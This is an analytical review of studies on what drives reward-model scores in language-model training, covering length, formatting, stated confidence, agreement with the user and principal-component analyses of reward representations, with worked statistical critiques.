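The regression was fitted to two small reward models from the OpenAssistant project, each with 435 million parameters. The earlier model was trained on three other datasets, including WebGPT, and the later one on those three plus the Anthropic pairs. The coefficient on harmlessness was −0.85 for the earlier model and 2.09 for the later one, while the coefficient on eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 2.09 points corresponds to an 89% chance of choosing a harmless reply over an otherwise equal harmful one, and a gap of 0.81 to a 69% chance of choosing an eloquent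 reply over an otherwise equal one that is not eloquent. Respect for privacy, helpfulness and positive sentiment also had some of the largest effects.

Adding the Anthropic comparison pairs turned a penalty for harmlessness into a large reward for it. This is some of the better evidence that comparisons can convey an attribute that no program could count. If comparisons do fail to convey some attributes, they evidently don't fail for all of them.

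The coefficients alone don't give an effective dimensionality, because a feature's share of the variance in scores also depends on how much the feature varies across replies. Suppose 5% of replies are harmful, half are eloquent, and the two labels are uncorrelated. Harmlessness then contributes 2.09² × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.21 to the variance of the scores, and eloquence contributes 0.81² × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.16. The two contributions are close, although one coefficient is more than twice the other. The published results focus on the coefficients and don't include an overall R², so it isn't clear how much of the variation in scores the 19 features explain together.

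Because of the pair baselines, a pair helps estimate β_j only if its two replies have different labels for feature j. GPT-4 Turbo gave both replies the same labels for helpfulness and harmlessness in 73% of pairs, so the coefficients on these two target features come from the remaining 27%, about 43,000 pairs.

The 2024 preprint of *SEAL* reports a check on GPT-4 Turbo's labels, in which two smaller language models, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B, relabelled 1% of the data. Their labels largely agreed with GPT-4 Turbo's for harmlessness and coherence, and somewhat less for helpfulness, but for sentiment and eloquence they were in some cases entirely uncorrelated. The figure of 0.81 therefore measures the effect of what GPT-4 Turbo counts as eloquence, and another labeller might produce a quite different number.

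The form also had no question about length. If eloquent replies tend to be long, a reward model that gives long replies higher scores will appear to favour eloquence. The omission could also help to explain the odd −0.85 for harmlessness in the earlier model. If harmless replies tend to be short, as Singhal and colleagues suggest, a model that scores by length will appear to penalise harmlessness. This is only a guess, and refusals, the most obvious kind of short harmless reply, did have their own label.

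Revel and colleagues also examined the pairs where the reward models disagreed with the human raters. The later model ranked 74% of pairs as the raters had, up from 57% for the earlier one. They then compared the raters' choices with those implied by GPT-4 Turbo's labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. The labels agreed with the raters on 86% of the pairs that both reward models had ranked as the raters did, but on only 34% of the pairs that both had ranked the other way. So when a reward model disagreed with the raters, it often gave the higher score to the reply that GPT-4 Turbo had labelled more helpful or harmless. Some of these apparent errors may be noise in the human choices, which no reward model should be expected to reproduce. Alternatively, the language models' judgements may reflect a shared standard of helpfulness that the raters don't use.

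### Newer reward models

All of those reward models are small and old by current standards. Yin, Liang and colleagues (2025) report a more recent correlation with length in *PiKa*, a set of training examples built around difficult, expert-level questions. Across 5,000 prompts, each with five candidate answers written by GPT-4o, the correlation between length in characters and reward was 0.31, which gives an R² of about 0.10. They conclude that length is not the dominant factor in the scores. They don't name the reward model for this analysis, but their default is Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which they describe as first on the RewardBench leaderboard.

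Their figure isn't directly comparable with those of Singhal and colleagues because it pools answers to different prompts. A pooled correlation combines the correlation among answers to the same prompt with the correlation between the prompts' averages. If half the variance in both length and score lies between prompts, the pooled correlation is the average of the two. A value of 0.31 could then come from correlations of 0.62 within prompts and 0 between them, or the reverse.

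They also found that the longest of the five candidates got the highest score on 30.8% of prompts, when chance alone would give 20%. If length and score have a bell-shaped joint distribution within each prompt, that share corresponds to a within-prompt correlation of a little under 0.3. So the relation seems weaker than the 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues found, and pooling alone doesn't explain the difference.

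The newer reward model's lower correlation with length may be due to the answers it scored. The PiKa answers are all long, at about 5,300 characters on average, and the top-scoring answers were only 7.5% longer than the bottom-scoring ones. A correlation shrinks when the thing it measures varies less. If a reward model with a correlation of 0.72 scored new answers whose lengths had a third of the original spread, and nothing else changed, the score variance due to length would fall to a ninth, from 0.52 to 0.058. The other 0.48 would stay, and the correlation would drop to 0.33. Without knowing the spread of lengths in PiKa, we can't tell how much of the difference is due to the reward model and how much to the answers.

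In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) regress the scores of current reward models on several attributes at once. They mainly study six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, including ArmoRM and two from the Skywork series. Part of their analysis uses HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rated each answer for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Together, those five ratings account for 31% to 42% of the variance in a reward model's scores among answers to the same prompt.

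So five broad attributes, including a human judgement of wordiness, leave 58% to 69% of that variance unexplained. Part of the gap must be measurement error, because even averages over several raters are noisy. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski put the reliability of HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings at 0.73, so 73% of the variance in the ratings would be reproducible. A crude correction, which treats the five ratings as a single measure with this reliability, divides the explained share by 0.73 and raises it to between 42% and 58%. Much of the variance would still be unexplained. But a rater who scores helpfulness has already weighed many things, so the regression can't show that five narrow features are enough to explain even this much.

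They also tried to predict the scores without human ratings. They trained four kinds of predictor, from linear regression to a small neural network, on a general-purpose embedding of each answer and some simple text features. On unseen prompts, the predictors explained 7% to 35% of the variance in the scores. The text features probably included length. If so, length and everything else the predictors could pick up from these inputs account for at most about a third of the variation. The rest might come from correctness and other aspects of content, which general embeddings represent poorly, or from differences between prompts.

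For the six main reward models, 34% to 64% of the variance in reward scores on HelpSteer2 is between prompts, while the human ratings of the same answers have almost no between-prompt variance. The five ratings explain only 6% to 33% of the between-prompt variance in scores. A study that pools answers from different prompts could therefore report a low R² mainly because of differences that don't affect which answer to a prompt scores higher.

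Whether an answer belongs to its prompt is an influential attribute, but it hardly appears in any of these regressions. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski scored answers under their own prompts, under other people's prompts and under a generic instruction, then fitted one model to all the scores. Whether the answer belonged to its prompt had the largest effect, 4 to 18 times as large as the effect of which answer was scored. In an ordinary dataset nearly every answer replies to its own prompt, so a regression attributes little or none of the variation in scores to this attribute.

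### Length and completeness

Even a perfectly measured correlation between score and length would not show that a reward model rewards length, because longer answers often contain more of what the user needs. A reward model that scored only completeness would tend to give them higher scores.

An example from Singhal and colleagues shows how hard it is to distinguish the effects of length and quality. A multiple-choice question asks which mixture a strong magnet will separate. Before reinforcement learning, the chatbot picks paper cups and plastic cups. Afterwards it correctly picks iron nails and aluminium nails, then spends a paragraph explaining magnetic separation and why each of the other options fails. The second answer is correct, more complete, and padded, and its greater length coincides with all three changes.

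This also affects the bucket analysis. If training teaches a chatbot to include a missing step, the answer gets longer and moves to another bucket, so the method counts the improvement as an effect of length. The 98% of WebGPT's gain that came with longer answers is therefore closer to an upper limit on the effect of length itself. Singhal and colleagues accept that optimising for length may be legitimate, because longer answers may be more informative, but they worry that the reward barely rose in any other way.

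Adding completeness to the regression corrects the estimated effect of length only to the extent that completeness is measured accurately. Suppose the score equals completeness and length has no effect. Suppose also that completeness and length have a correlation of 0.8, and that raters measure completeness with a reliability of 0.73, the figure for helpfulness in HelpSteer2. With every variable scaled to variance 1, a regression of the score on both gives completeness a coefficient of 0.58 and length a coefficient of 0.41. Length is measured without error, so it predicts some of the variation in completeness that the ratings miss. More data would make the estimate of 0.41 more precise but would not bring it closer to the true value of zero.

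Conversely, a weak correlation can hide an effect of length. If the correlation between detail and length is 0.8 and the score is detail minus 0.8 times length, the score has no correlation with length, even though the reward model penalises every extra word that adds no detail. A mild correlation like the one in PiKa is therefore compatible with a reward model that ignores length and with one that rewards detail and penalises padding.

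People's ratings have the same ambiguity. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) relates features of chatbot answers to the ratings that users gave them. With the prompt, chatbot and answer position held constant, length had the strongest association with the ratings, although the survey had never asked users whether they valued it. In later turns, where both answers came from the same chatbot, length had a weight of 1.84, compared with 1.12 for relevance and 0.83 for coherence. The features together still predicted preferences poorly in those turns, where weights estimated on the first turn identified the preferred answer in only 54.8% of pairs.

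The weight on length was higher for long prompts and for controversial topics. This is roughly what we would expect if length is a proxy for thoroughness, since detailed requests and disputed subjects need fuller answers. A preference for length itself could also explain the result, because its strength might vary between conversations.

The correlations of 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues measured are therefore compatible with both failed transmission and narrow choices. To test whether a reward model responds to length itself, researchers need answers that differ in length but not in content.

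## Tests that change one feature at a time

A counterfactual edit changes one feature of an answer. Both versions respond to the same prompt and should make the same claims, so neither the topic nor the facts can explain a difference in score.

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) contrasts such edits with a naive estimate, the average score of answers that have an attribute minus the average score of answers that don't. The naive estimate also includes the effects of anything that correlates with the attribute, such as typos that happen to be more common in negative film reviews.

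An edit-based estimate requires the same answer with and without the attribute. A dataset contains only one of these versions, so Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o write the other, with instructions such as to make an answer longer but change nothing else.

### Rewriting twice

GPT-4o doesn't follow that instruction exactly. For example, it also corrects spelling, even when not asked to. To see how much this matters, Reber and colleagues chose an attribute that should have no effect on the score: whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that start with one.

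One of these reviews, full of misspelled words, scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant instead of a vowel but also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. A reader comparing the two versions could attribute the whole 2-point increase to the change of first letter.

To fix this, the researchers have GPT-4o undo its change, then compare the two rewrites. The second rewrite of this review started with a vowel again and also scored −5.6, so the estimated effect is zero. Both rewrites have correct spelling, so its benefit cancels out. Over the whole set of reviews, the naive and single-rewrite estimates moved further from zero as the researchers added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero. In another test, they replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier and made the long reviews increasingly likely to be positive. The naive estimate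 of the effect of length grew with that correlation, while the double-rewrite estimate again stayed near zero.

The proof that the errors cancel needs two assumptions. The side effects of a rewrite must not depend on its direction, and they must change the score by the same amount whether or not the answer has the attribute. The first assumption is reasonable for typos, which GPT-4o fixes in both directions, but harder to accept for length. If GPT-4o adds a relevant fact whenever it lengthens an answer and drops one whenever it shortens it, the long version always has an extra fact, and the method counts that fact's effect on the score as an effect of length.

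Reber and colleagues accept that some ambiguity is unavoidable, because the wording of the instruction determines which attribute GPT-4o changes. Some answers can't sensibly be edited. For example, when told to make a neutral question about folding clothes sound negative, GPT-4o wrote a question about whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size".

Reber and colleagues compared the naive and double-rewrite estimates for several reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench at the time. The naive estimates were much larger for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller for sentiment. They suggest that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. The company NCSOFT designed one of the models to correct several biases in an earlier model, FsfairX, including its preference for length. By the double-rewrite estimate, the new model corrected that preference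 less than the naive comparison suggests, and it may have started to penalise complexity.

Eight randomly chosen answers, published with their ArmoRM scores, show how large the correction can be. The answers come from ELI5, a forum where people ask for simple explanations. One of them, an informal post about shooting games written largely in lower case, scored 0.117. GPT-4o's longer version scored 0.155, and when GPT-4o shortened that version, it scored 0.147. So lengthening and tidying the post added 0.038, while shortening it took away only 0.008. Across all eight answers, the average length effect is 0.019 when the originals are compared with the first rewrites, but 0.002 when the first rewrites are compared with the second. With eight answers, 0.002 is too small to distinguish from zero.

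These results don't contradict the correlations of 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues found. They used different reward models, and a single chatbot wrote the answers for each dataset. Differences in spelling or tidiness between human authors therefore couldn't have produced the correlations, although differences in completeness between answers could have.

### Style against substance

An edit can show that a reward model responds to length without showing whether the response is strong enough to matter. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, therefore built a benchmark that sets style against correctness. They started by collecting a correct and an incorrect answer to each prompt:

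- For chat prompts, GPT-4o wrote an answer and then a version containing a factual error, and people checked both.
- For mathematics and programming, GPT-4o answered each problem several times. The researchers kept one answer that passed an automatic check and one that failed.
- For safety, the correct answer refuses a harmful request or helps with a harmless one that merely sounds alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. The incorrect answer does the opposite.

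These answers are long and mostly use Markdown, the markup that produces headings, bold text and lists. GPT-4o then removed the Markdown to make a long plain version, and summarised the plain version to make a short one. In the chat section, the correct answers average 423 tokens with Markdown, 351 in the long plain version and 40 in the short version. Pairing each version of the correct answer with each version of the incorrect answer gives nine comparisons, which fall into three groups.

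| | Incorrect answer: short | Incorrect answer: long plain | Incorrect answer: long Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct answer: short** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Correct answer: long plain** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Correct answer: long Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

The correct answer has the more elaborate style in the Easy comparisons, and the incorrect answer does in the Hard comparisons. In the Normal comparisons, both answers have the same style. Random guessing would get 50% on each group.

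A reward model that scores answers only on style, preferring longer and more formatted ones, would get 100% on Easy, about 50% on Normal and 0% on Hard. One that ignores style and prefers the correct answer three times out of four would get 75% on all three. Normal accuracy above 50% is therefore evidence that content affects the score, and a gap between Easy and Hard is evidence that style does. A reward model that chose at random would get 50% on Hard, so a figure well below that means style is overriding content. The average over the three groups hides these effects, since the style-only model would average 50%, the same as one choosing at random.

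Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. The table shows four of them, and a more recent one from *Patterning in Practice*.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| BTRM_Qwen2_7b_0613 | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B reward model (2026) | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |

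The Skywork model had the highest average in the original tests, 70.1%. It ranked three quarters of the matched-style pairs correctly, so its scores depend on more than style. But when style favoured the wrong answer, it ranked slightly under half of the pairs correctly.

We can roughly compare content and style on the same scale by assuming that the difference in score between two answers is the sum of a content advantage, a style advantage and bell-shaped variation from pair to pair. The Skywork model's Normal accuracy then implies a content advantage of 0.67 standard deviations, and its Easy and Hard accuracies imply a style advantage of 0.66, so the two nearly cancel in the Hard group. The BTRM model has a content advantage of 0.52 and a style advantage of 0.86. SOLAR's style advantage is −0.16, so it gives somewhat higher scores to shorter and plainer answers.

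Accuracy varied widely between the subjects included in these averages. The Skywork model's accuracy over all nine comparisons was 95.7% for safety, 69.5% for chat, 60.6% for mathematics and 54.5% for programming. On the Hard comparisons, it fell to 28.4% for mathematics and 30.7% for programming. A refusal is obvious from the first sentence, but finding a mistake in a proof or a program means following it step by step. Style seems to determine the ranking mainly where the reward model can't evaluate the content.

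Liu and colleagues give an example in which the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B scores three one-sentence explanations of Schrödinger's cat. The correct one says the cat illustrates superposition and scores 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" makes the sentence wrong but lowers the score only to 4.47. Adding seven words about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raises its score to 4.66, a change 19 times as large as the one caused by the factual error.

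Giving a reward model several outputs doesn't automatically solve the problem. Nemotron-340B-Reward scores correctness and verbosity separately. Its correctness scores distinguished right answers from wrong ones in the safety section, but the scores of the two groups largely overlapped in mathematics and programming, so the poor rankings there can't be entirely due to combining many attributes into one number.

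The style edits also affect content. A short chat answer has about a ninth as many tokens as the long plain one, so it leaves out explanation that a reader might want. Low Hard accuracy therefore shows reliance on length, formatting and detail together. Answers matched for style also differ somewhat in length. In the chat section, incorrect long plain answers average 406 tokens and correct ones 351. This difference strengthens the evidence that content affects scores, because a preference for length would push Normal accuracy on those pairs below 50%.

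### More recent tests of length

The original pattern still appears in the table's Gemma 2 9B model. *Patterning in Practice* reports that model's scores as averages over five training runs on version 0.2 of the Skywork preference data. The model is an untreated baseline, though, and developers can now do better. According to the same paper, a series of reward models trained on 26 million curated pairs is the most robust to length and formatting on this benchmark, and changing the weight of each training pair can also raise Hard accuracy. A score near or below 50% on the Hard comparisons therefore results from particular data and training, and other reward models needn't score that low.

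The effect of length has reversed in some newer reward models. *One Bias After Another* tests this on grade-school math problems, using a correct solution (about 171 words on average), an incorrect one (about 184), and a wordier version of the correct one (about 477). A reward model unaffected by length would score either version of the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often.

An older reward model based on DeBERTa chose concise correct solutions over incorrect ones no more often than chance, but usually chose the wordy correct solutions. Several newer reward models were instead less accurate when the correct solution was wordy. The researchers attribute this to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for long answers. Length still counts as a feature in these newer models, because their scores depend on it whether they reward or penalize it.

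None of these tests involves people choosing between the edited answers. People checked the facts in Liu and colleagues' chat answers, but a hurried rater might also have chosen the long, well-formatted answer with the mistake in it. A reward model that fails the Hard comparisons could have learned this preference for length and formatting from raters, or developed it even though raters didn't share it.

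### The same edits judged by reward models and people

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tests reward models and people on the same edited pairs of answers. The researchers varied five attributes: length, structure (such as list formatting), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each attribute, they used the double rewrite to produce two versions of an answer to each of 100 questions, one with more of the attribute and one with less. Four reward models trained on the Skywork data scored both versions.

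Three people also judged each pair, with ties allowed, and the majority decided. For four of the attributes, the judges were paid online workers who had passed a screening test for AI tasks and had to justify every choice in writing. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions were about research on language processing. The human figure for vagueness is therefore the least reliable of the five, since the researchers knew what they were looking for.

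The table shows how often the reward models and the people favoured the version with more of the attribute.

| Attribute increased | Reward models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much lower |
| Structure | 89.5% | about the same |
| Sycophancy | somewhat lower than people | about 50% |

The reward models mildly preferred longer versions, while people preferred shorter ones two times out of three. On jargon, the reward models were close to indifferent, at 47.5%, while people strongly disliked it. Failing to penalize something people dislike is a different failure from rewarding it. A researcher who looked only at the reward models would have missed the problem with jargon, because 47.5% looks like no bias.

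With about 90 pairs for each attribute, the standard error of each human percentage is around 5 points, so gaps of more than 26 points are very unlikely to be chance. Agreement on individual pairs is harder to interpret. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs overall, and on more than half for jargon and vagueness. If two judges chose independently, and one favoured the jargon-filled answer 47.5% of the time and the other 20.9%, they would disagree on 48.5% of pairs. The scores therefore seem to have contained no information about which jargon-filled answers people would accept.

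But people also disagreed with one another. The published agreement figure for length is 71.9%, counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds. That implies the vote was unanimous on only about 16% of the pairs. Three people voting at random would be unanimous on 25%, or somewhat less with the option to call a tie. The majority verdict on length for any single pair was therefore close to noise, and no reward model could have predicted it well, although the overall preference for shorter versions is much more reliable.

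The edits also changed attributes other than the ones they were labeled with. In a published example, the short answer says that regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version says that people "may experience" enhanced "cardiovascular system functionality" and "muscular fortification", and it recommends at least 30 minutes a day, so it is also more hedged, more technical and more specific. People may have disliked the wording more than the length. This doesn't affect the comparison between reward models and people, because both judged the same text, but it makes it harder to tell which attribute they disagreed about.

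If narrow choices fully explained a low feature count, reward models and people should favour the edited versions about equally often. They do for structure, and roughly for sycophancy. Reward models could well have learned the preference for lists from raters. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork training pairs, the structured answer was chosen in 65.5% of the pairs where only one answer was structured.

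People's choices depended on length, jargon and vagueness in ways that the reward models' scores did not reproduce, as the failed-transmission explanation predicts. On average over the five attributes, having more of the attribute correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's choices.

This is good evidence for failed transmission, but the online workers were not the people whose choices trained the reward models. They also worked under better conditions than many raters do, with a screening test, a limit of three judgements each per study and a written reason for every answer. In the training sample, when only one answer in a pair had jargon, raters chose it 54.4% of the time, so a reward model that is nearly indifferent to jargon has learned its training data fairly well. The disagreement may come from differences between the two groups of raters, or from differences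 between ordinary pairs, where jargon often comes with real expertise, and edited pairs, where it doesn't.

That defence is weaker for length and vagueness. Each had about the same correlation with the choices in the training sample as with people's choices on the edited pairs, but the reward models usually scored the longer and vaguer versions higher. At least part of the preference seems to have arisen in training, as it did for the WebGPT reward model of Singhal and colleagues.

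### Stated confidence and hedging

Confidence can be edited more cleanly than length, because changing a single number can change an answer's stated confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a confidence rating from 0 to 10 to the end of answers from RewardBench. They also added a request for this to the prompt, so that the rating would make sense. Each answer had a low-confidence version (0 to 3) and a high-confidence version (7 to 10) that were otherwise identical.

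The reward models, including ArmoRM, consistently gave higher scores to the version with a high confidence rating. This is reasonable for good answers, but they also did it for answers that the benchmark marks as rejected, where a low rating would usually be more appropriate. In another test, the good answer carried a low rating and the rejected answer a high one. The rejected answer then won in substantially more pairs, so the rating could outweigh whatever had made the other answer better.

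A rejected answer can be correct, since it only has to be worse than its partner, so high confidence in it may sometimes be justified. *One Bias After Another* avoids this problem by using questions with known answers, from four benchmarks of mathematics, common sense and general knowledge. The researchers compared a direct answer ("The answer is...") with a hedged one that starts by saying the speaker isn't entirely sure. They argue that a reward model capable of the task should rank a direct correct answer first, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged incorrect answer and a direct incorrect answer.

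All five reward models in the study, four of them recent and near the top of the leaderboards, got the bottom of this ranking wrong. They scored incorrect answers higher without a hedge than with one. Hedging the correct answer also reduced the models' accuracy at choosing it over an incorrect answer, by an average of 22.6%.

The hedge adds several words, so length could explain a little of this in reward models that penalise wordiness. A further test avoids this problem by adding a label of low, medium or high confidence to each correct answer. For each question, the researchers recorded which label gave the correct answer its highest score, and whether the reward model had ranked that answer first among the unlabelled options. These two results would be correlated if the effect of the label depended on whether the model could identify the correct answer, but not if the model simply added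 a bonus for high confidence.

| Reward model | Correlation between best label and correctness |
|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.35 |
| Allen AI's Llama 3.1 8B reward model | 0.27 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 0.18 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 0.07 |
| DeBERTa-based reward model | 0.00 |

The older DeBERTa model's response to confidence was unrelated to whether it had the right answer, although that model also did poorly on the questions. In the larger recent models, the response depended partly on the content. A regression with one coefficient for confidence would therefore misdescribe these models, because it treats confidence as a separate surface feature that adds a fixed number of points to every answer. Even 0.35 is far from ideal, however.

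It isn't obvious where the preference for high confidence comes from. Leng and colleagues point out that preference datasets rarely contain prompts asking for a confidence rating, or answers that give one. Raters are therefore very unlikely to have taught a reward model directly to prefer a "9". Perhaps the model is extending a preference for assertive wording that it learned from ordinary pairs, in which case raters' response to assertive answers matters. Either way, this is a clear case of failed transmission, because a reward model can't learn the difference between a justified high rating and an unjustified one from data in which no pair contrasts them.

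### Other attributes and unusual text

Editing the prompt can reveal features that can't be found by examining the answer alone. *One Bias After Another* also takes questions that a reward model gets right when the user offers no opinion, then adds a suggested answer to the user's message. When the suggestion was wrong, the reward models switched to agreeing with it on 24% to 63% of questions. The two Skywork models with 8 billion parameters were the least affected, at 24% and 31%. The candidate answers were the same with and without the suggestion, so the suggestion must have caused the change in ranking.

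The order of options in a multiple-choice question also affected the rankings, with accuracy varying by 2 to 28% depending on where the correct option appeared. Together, these tests found effects from correctness, vagueness, spelling, agreement with the user and the position of an answer, in addition to length, formatting and stated confidence. No single reward model went through all the tests, and some of the effects may be small, since most of the studies report how often an edit changed the ranking, not how far it moved the score.

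Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* that leading reward models can also score meaningless text above good answers. So even if a few features explain the scores of ordinary answers, other features may affect the scores of other kinds of text.

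## What the internal representations show

Changing the text of an answer shows which attributes affect the score, but not how the reward model computes it. Researchers who have the model's weights can also study φ, the vector the network computes from the prompt and answer, and compare it with the score the linear head w produces from φ. An attribute can be easy to read from φ and still not affect the score, because the head may give it no weight.

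### Principal components as reward models

Luo and colleagues took about 550,000 preference pairs, some labelled by people and some by GPT, and computed φ for every answer. For each pair they subtracted the rejected answer's vector from the chosen answer's:

z = φ(x, chosen) − φ(x, rejected)

A linear head w ranks a pair of responses correctly if w·z is positive, where z is the preferred response's representation minus the rejected one's. The researchers applied PCA to these differences and used each component as a head, with no further training. PCA doesn't determine which direction along a component corresponds to better responses, so they included each component with both signs. They call the result a Decomposed Reward Model.

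With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma network, the first component alone scored 0.735 on RewardBench, and a head trained on the same pairs in the usual way scored 0.733. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama network, the component scored 0.869 and the trained head 0.862. Most of the strongest components had an index below 40, and the benefit of combining more heads levelled off near 100 heads (50 components with two signs each).

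Some single components did far better than the trained head on narrow attributes. The table shows the Gemma results on RPR, a test set for preferences that depend on what a particular user wants.

| Attribute | Trained head | Best single component |
|---|---|---|
| Humour and entertainment | 0.690 | 0.964 |
| User-friendliness | 0.506 | 0.798 |
| Storytelling | 0.662 | 0.825 |
| Linguistic creativity | 0.817 | 0.885 |
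| Scientific rigour | 0.881 | 0.881 |

Luo and colleagues picked the best of 100 heads on the same examples they used to report its accuracy, which inflates the right-hand column. The published figures for humour are consistent with 84 test pairs. With that many pairs, the best of 100 heads would score about 0.64 even if every head performed at chance. Luck therefore can't explain the 0.964 for humour, but it may explain some of the smaller gains.

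Both networks were already reward models before the experiment, and reward training tends to separate good answers from bad ones in φ, so it isn't surprising that the direction of greatest spread ranks answers about as well as a new head does.

### Does high variance indicate preference?

Luo and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for PCA. They centre the differences so that z averages zero, then look for the w that maximises the average log-likelihood of the choices minus a penalty, λ|w|², on large weights. At the maximum,

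average of (1 − σ(w·z)) z = 2λw

where σ is the logistic function. For small x, they approximate 1 − σ(x) as ½ + cx, with c an unspecified constant. The ½ drops out because z averages zero, which leaves

cΣw = 2λw

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the differences. Eigenvectors of Σ satisfy an equation of this form, and the principal components are the eigenvectors of Σ. They conclude that under certain conditions a trained head lines up with a principal component, though they describe the connection as approximate.

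The paper never works out c, and its sign undoes the argument. The slope of σ at zero is ¼, so 1 − σ(x) is approximately ½ − x/4, and c is −¼. Substituting this gives

Σw = −8λw

A covariance matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so the only solution is w = 0. This result doesn't depend on the approximation. Because log σ curves downwards, if w·z averages zero, the likelihood lost on the pairs that w ranks wrongly is at least as large as that gained on the others. No head can then do better than one that gives every answer the same score and every choice a probability of 50%.

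The paper's first version of the problem fixes the length of w at 1, which rules out w = 0. The average log-likelihood is then approximately −log 2 − (variance of w·z)/8. This approximation is highest in the direction where the variance is smallest, which is the last principal component rather than the first.

What a head can learn from is the average difference between chosen and rejected answers, which centring removes. If that average, m, is kept, the same approximation gives

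w ≈ 2(M + 8λI)⁻¹m

where M is the average of zzᵀ and I is the identity matrix. This solution starts from the average difference and reduces the weight on directions where the differences vary a lot.

For example, suppose that chosen answers exceed rejected ones by 1 on average along one direction, with a standard deviation of 1. Along another direction, the average difference is 0 and the standard deviation is 10. PCA puts the noisier direction first, although it ranks only half of the pairs correctly. The other direction ranks 84% correctly if the differences are normally distributed.

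PCA also makes almost no use of the raters' choices. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers in a pair turns z into −z, which leaves zzᵀ unchanged. Without centring, PCA would find the same components even if the choices were random. With centring, the choices affect the components only through the mean of z, which is subtracted first. The components describe how two answers to a prompt tend to differ, and the choices are used later to pick a sign or a weight for each component.

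The large first component may still predict preferences in a reward model. If training separates some pairs much more than others, the score direction can have both a large average difference and a large variance. Only experiments on trained reward models can show how far this holds.

### What random directions achieve

In the main experiments, Luo and colleagues adapted the heads to each attribute. They took a few labelled pairs (5 per attribute in RPR and 15 per category in RewardBench), gave more weight to heads with lower loss on those pairs, and tested the weighted combination on the rest. They did the same with 100 random heads. The table gives the result for the better of two ways of drawing the random heads.

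| Test set and network | Trained head, not adapted | Random heads, adapted | Components, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPR, Gemma 2B | 0.714 | 0.848 | 0.900 |
| RPR, Llama 8B | 0.844 | 0.875 | 0.931 |
| RewardBench, Gemma 2B | 0.733 | 0.787 | 0.814 |
| RewardBench, Llama 8B | 0.871 | 0.868 | 0.885 |

On RPR with Gemma, the PCA components score 18.6 points higher than the trained head, and random heads score 13.4 points higher. So most of the gain comes from a few labelled pairs that show which attribute is relevant, and the trained head is not given these pairs. The remaining 5.2 points are evidence in favour of PCA. With Llama, random heads achieve a much smaller share of the gain on RPR and none of it on RewardBench.

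The best evidence for PCA is probably a test on Gemma-2-9B-it, a chat model not trained as a reward model. Adapted components scored 0.796 on RPR, compared with 0.746 for the trained head and 0.630 for random heads. On RewardBench, they scored 0.830, compared with 0.759 for the trained head and 0.770 for random heads. The paper reports gains of 7.8% and 26% over the trained head, but those percentages match the gains over random heads. The gains over the trained head are 9.4% on RewardBench and 6.7% on RPR.

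The weights learned for the storytelling and humour attributes have a correlation of about 0.87, so the two names may refer to nearly the same directions in φ. The weights for storytelling and scientific rigour have a correlation of −0.35. Fifty components are therefore enough to represent a range of different tastes, but this doesn't show how many of them a single score depends on.

### Models with several labelled scores

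Principal components have no names, and Luo and colleagues didn't inspect each one to see what it measured. In multi-head reward models, people name the attributes being scored. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers fit a regression from a trained reward model's hidden states to ratings of separate attributes, such as helpfulness and verbosity. A weighted sum of the predicted ratings gives the final score. ArmoRM is one such model, with 19 objectives and weights that depend on the prompt.

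The nineteen labels may not correspond to independent features. If all the scores had equal variance and every pair had a correlation of 0.8, their participation ratio would be 1.5. At a correlation of 0.5, it would be 3.5. High correlations are likely because raters who are impressed by an answer may score it higher on correctness, coherence and helpfulness together, and because wrong answers are seldom helpful.

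When scores are correlated, an unwanted attribute can also enter the total several times. If the helpfulness score rises with length, removing the verbosity score from the sum leaves much of the effect of length. ArmoRM therefore corrects for verbosity. The simplest such correction subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the other scores, chosen so that the adjusted score has zero correlation with the verbosity score on a reference set of answers.

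Suppose helpfulness and verbosity scores both have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8 on the reference set. The corrected score is helpfulness minus 0.8 times verbosity. On a new set of answers where the correlation is 0.3, the corrected score correlates at −0.46 with verbosity, so it penalises long answers. The subtraction also removes any real helpfulness that comes with length, such as an extra step in an explanation.

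Labels don't guarantee accuracy either. Zhang and colleagues list RewardBench 2 scores of 66.5 for ArmoRM and 71.8 for a single-score Skywork model of the same size, although differences in training data could explain the gap.

### Probing for named attributes

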